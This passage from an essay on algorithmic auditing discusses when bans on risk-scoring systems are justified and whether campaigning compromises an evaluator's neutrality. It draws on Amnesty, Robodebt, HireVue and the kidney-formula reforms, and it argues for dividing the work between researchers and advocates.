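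Amnesty's case is strongest in policing, where the records reflect police choices most heavily and a mistaken suspicion can end in violence or jail. It is also strong where officials use a score to justify home visits. It is weaker for checks that barely burden the person, such as comparing a declared income with tax records and asking about any difference. Robodebt shows that even these checks can do great harm if officials treat a difference as proof of a debt.

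Evaluators who support a ban should also say what they want done about human discretion. An agency that investigates only on individual evidence still relies on someone to decide what counts as evidence. It should record the reason for each investigation and compare the results by group, so that the next evaluator can see whether the old pattern continues without the model.

### Whether campaigning costs an evaluator its neutrality

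Amnesty openly campaigns, and a reader may wonder whether it would have published the opposite conclusion. An evaluator who campaigns will face the same doubt. Someone who has spent two years calling for a ban has a personal stake in the next result and may choose the measure that makes the system look worst. Amsterdam's figures could support a charge of bias in either direction, depending on the measure chosen. Institutions may also refuse access to a known opponent, and people who dislike the campaign may dismiss accurate numbers.

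Pressing for change has real costs, but staying out of politics does not make an evaluator neutral. HireVue paid for its own audit and limited its scope. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors with a contract face conflicts of interest and censorship, while those without one face retaliation and doubts about their legitimacy. An evaluator that never recommends anything because it wants another contract usually favors the client.

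Recommending a change compromises an evaluator's neutrality much less than campaigning for one. The hospital's team can recommend both reserved slots and retraining because they worked together in the trial, and readers can check whether the result supports that advice. If the team then lobbies the legislature, raises money for the cause and speaks at rallies, it will find it harder to report that the next trial failed. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing their measures before they see the data, publishing the data where privacy allows, and having someone who disagrees with them review the analysis.

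Another option is to split the roles between organisations. The kidney case worked roughly this way, though nobody planned it. Researchers studied the formulas, clinicians and communities campaigned, a task force chose the replacement, and OPTN made the rule. Academic hospitals then studied the effects using a national database. Rohan Khazanchi, who led that study, openly favours such efforts to repair past harm in his comments in Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms*. The results still have value because others can analyse the same database, and the study reported unwelcome findings such as the levelling off.

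Birhane and colleagues give a practical reason for dividing the work this way. Campaign groups tend to be good at publicity and advocacy but sometimes lack technical skill, and academics often have the opposite strengths. In the hospital's city, a test firm could publish the appointment figures, a patients' association could press for reserved slots, and the accreditor could decide whether to require them. A university team with no part in the campaign could measure the result a year later.

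Dividing the work between the evaluator and campaigners can fail. Campaigners may turn "we do not know the cause" into "nurses discriminate", so the evaluator must be as willing to correct allies in public as opponents. If the evaluator and the campaign share a funder or board members, both should say so. Often there is no patients' association to take the work on, particularly where the people harmed are poor, scattered or afraid of the institution. Sending the report to a campaign group therefore does not end the evaluator's duty. The evaluator should ask whether the group has agreed to act and has the money to do so. If no group has, the evaluator should itself take the evidence to the rule-maker.
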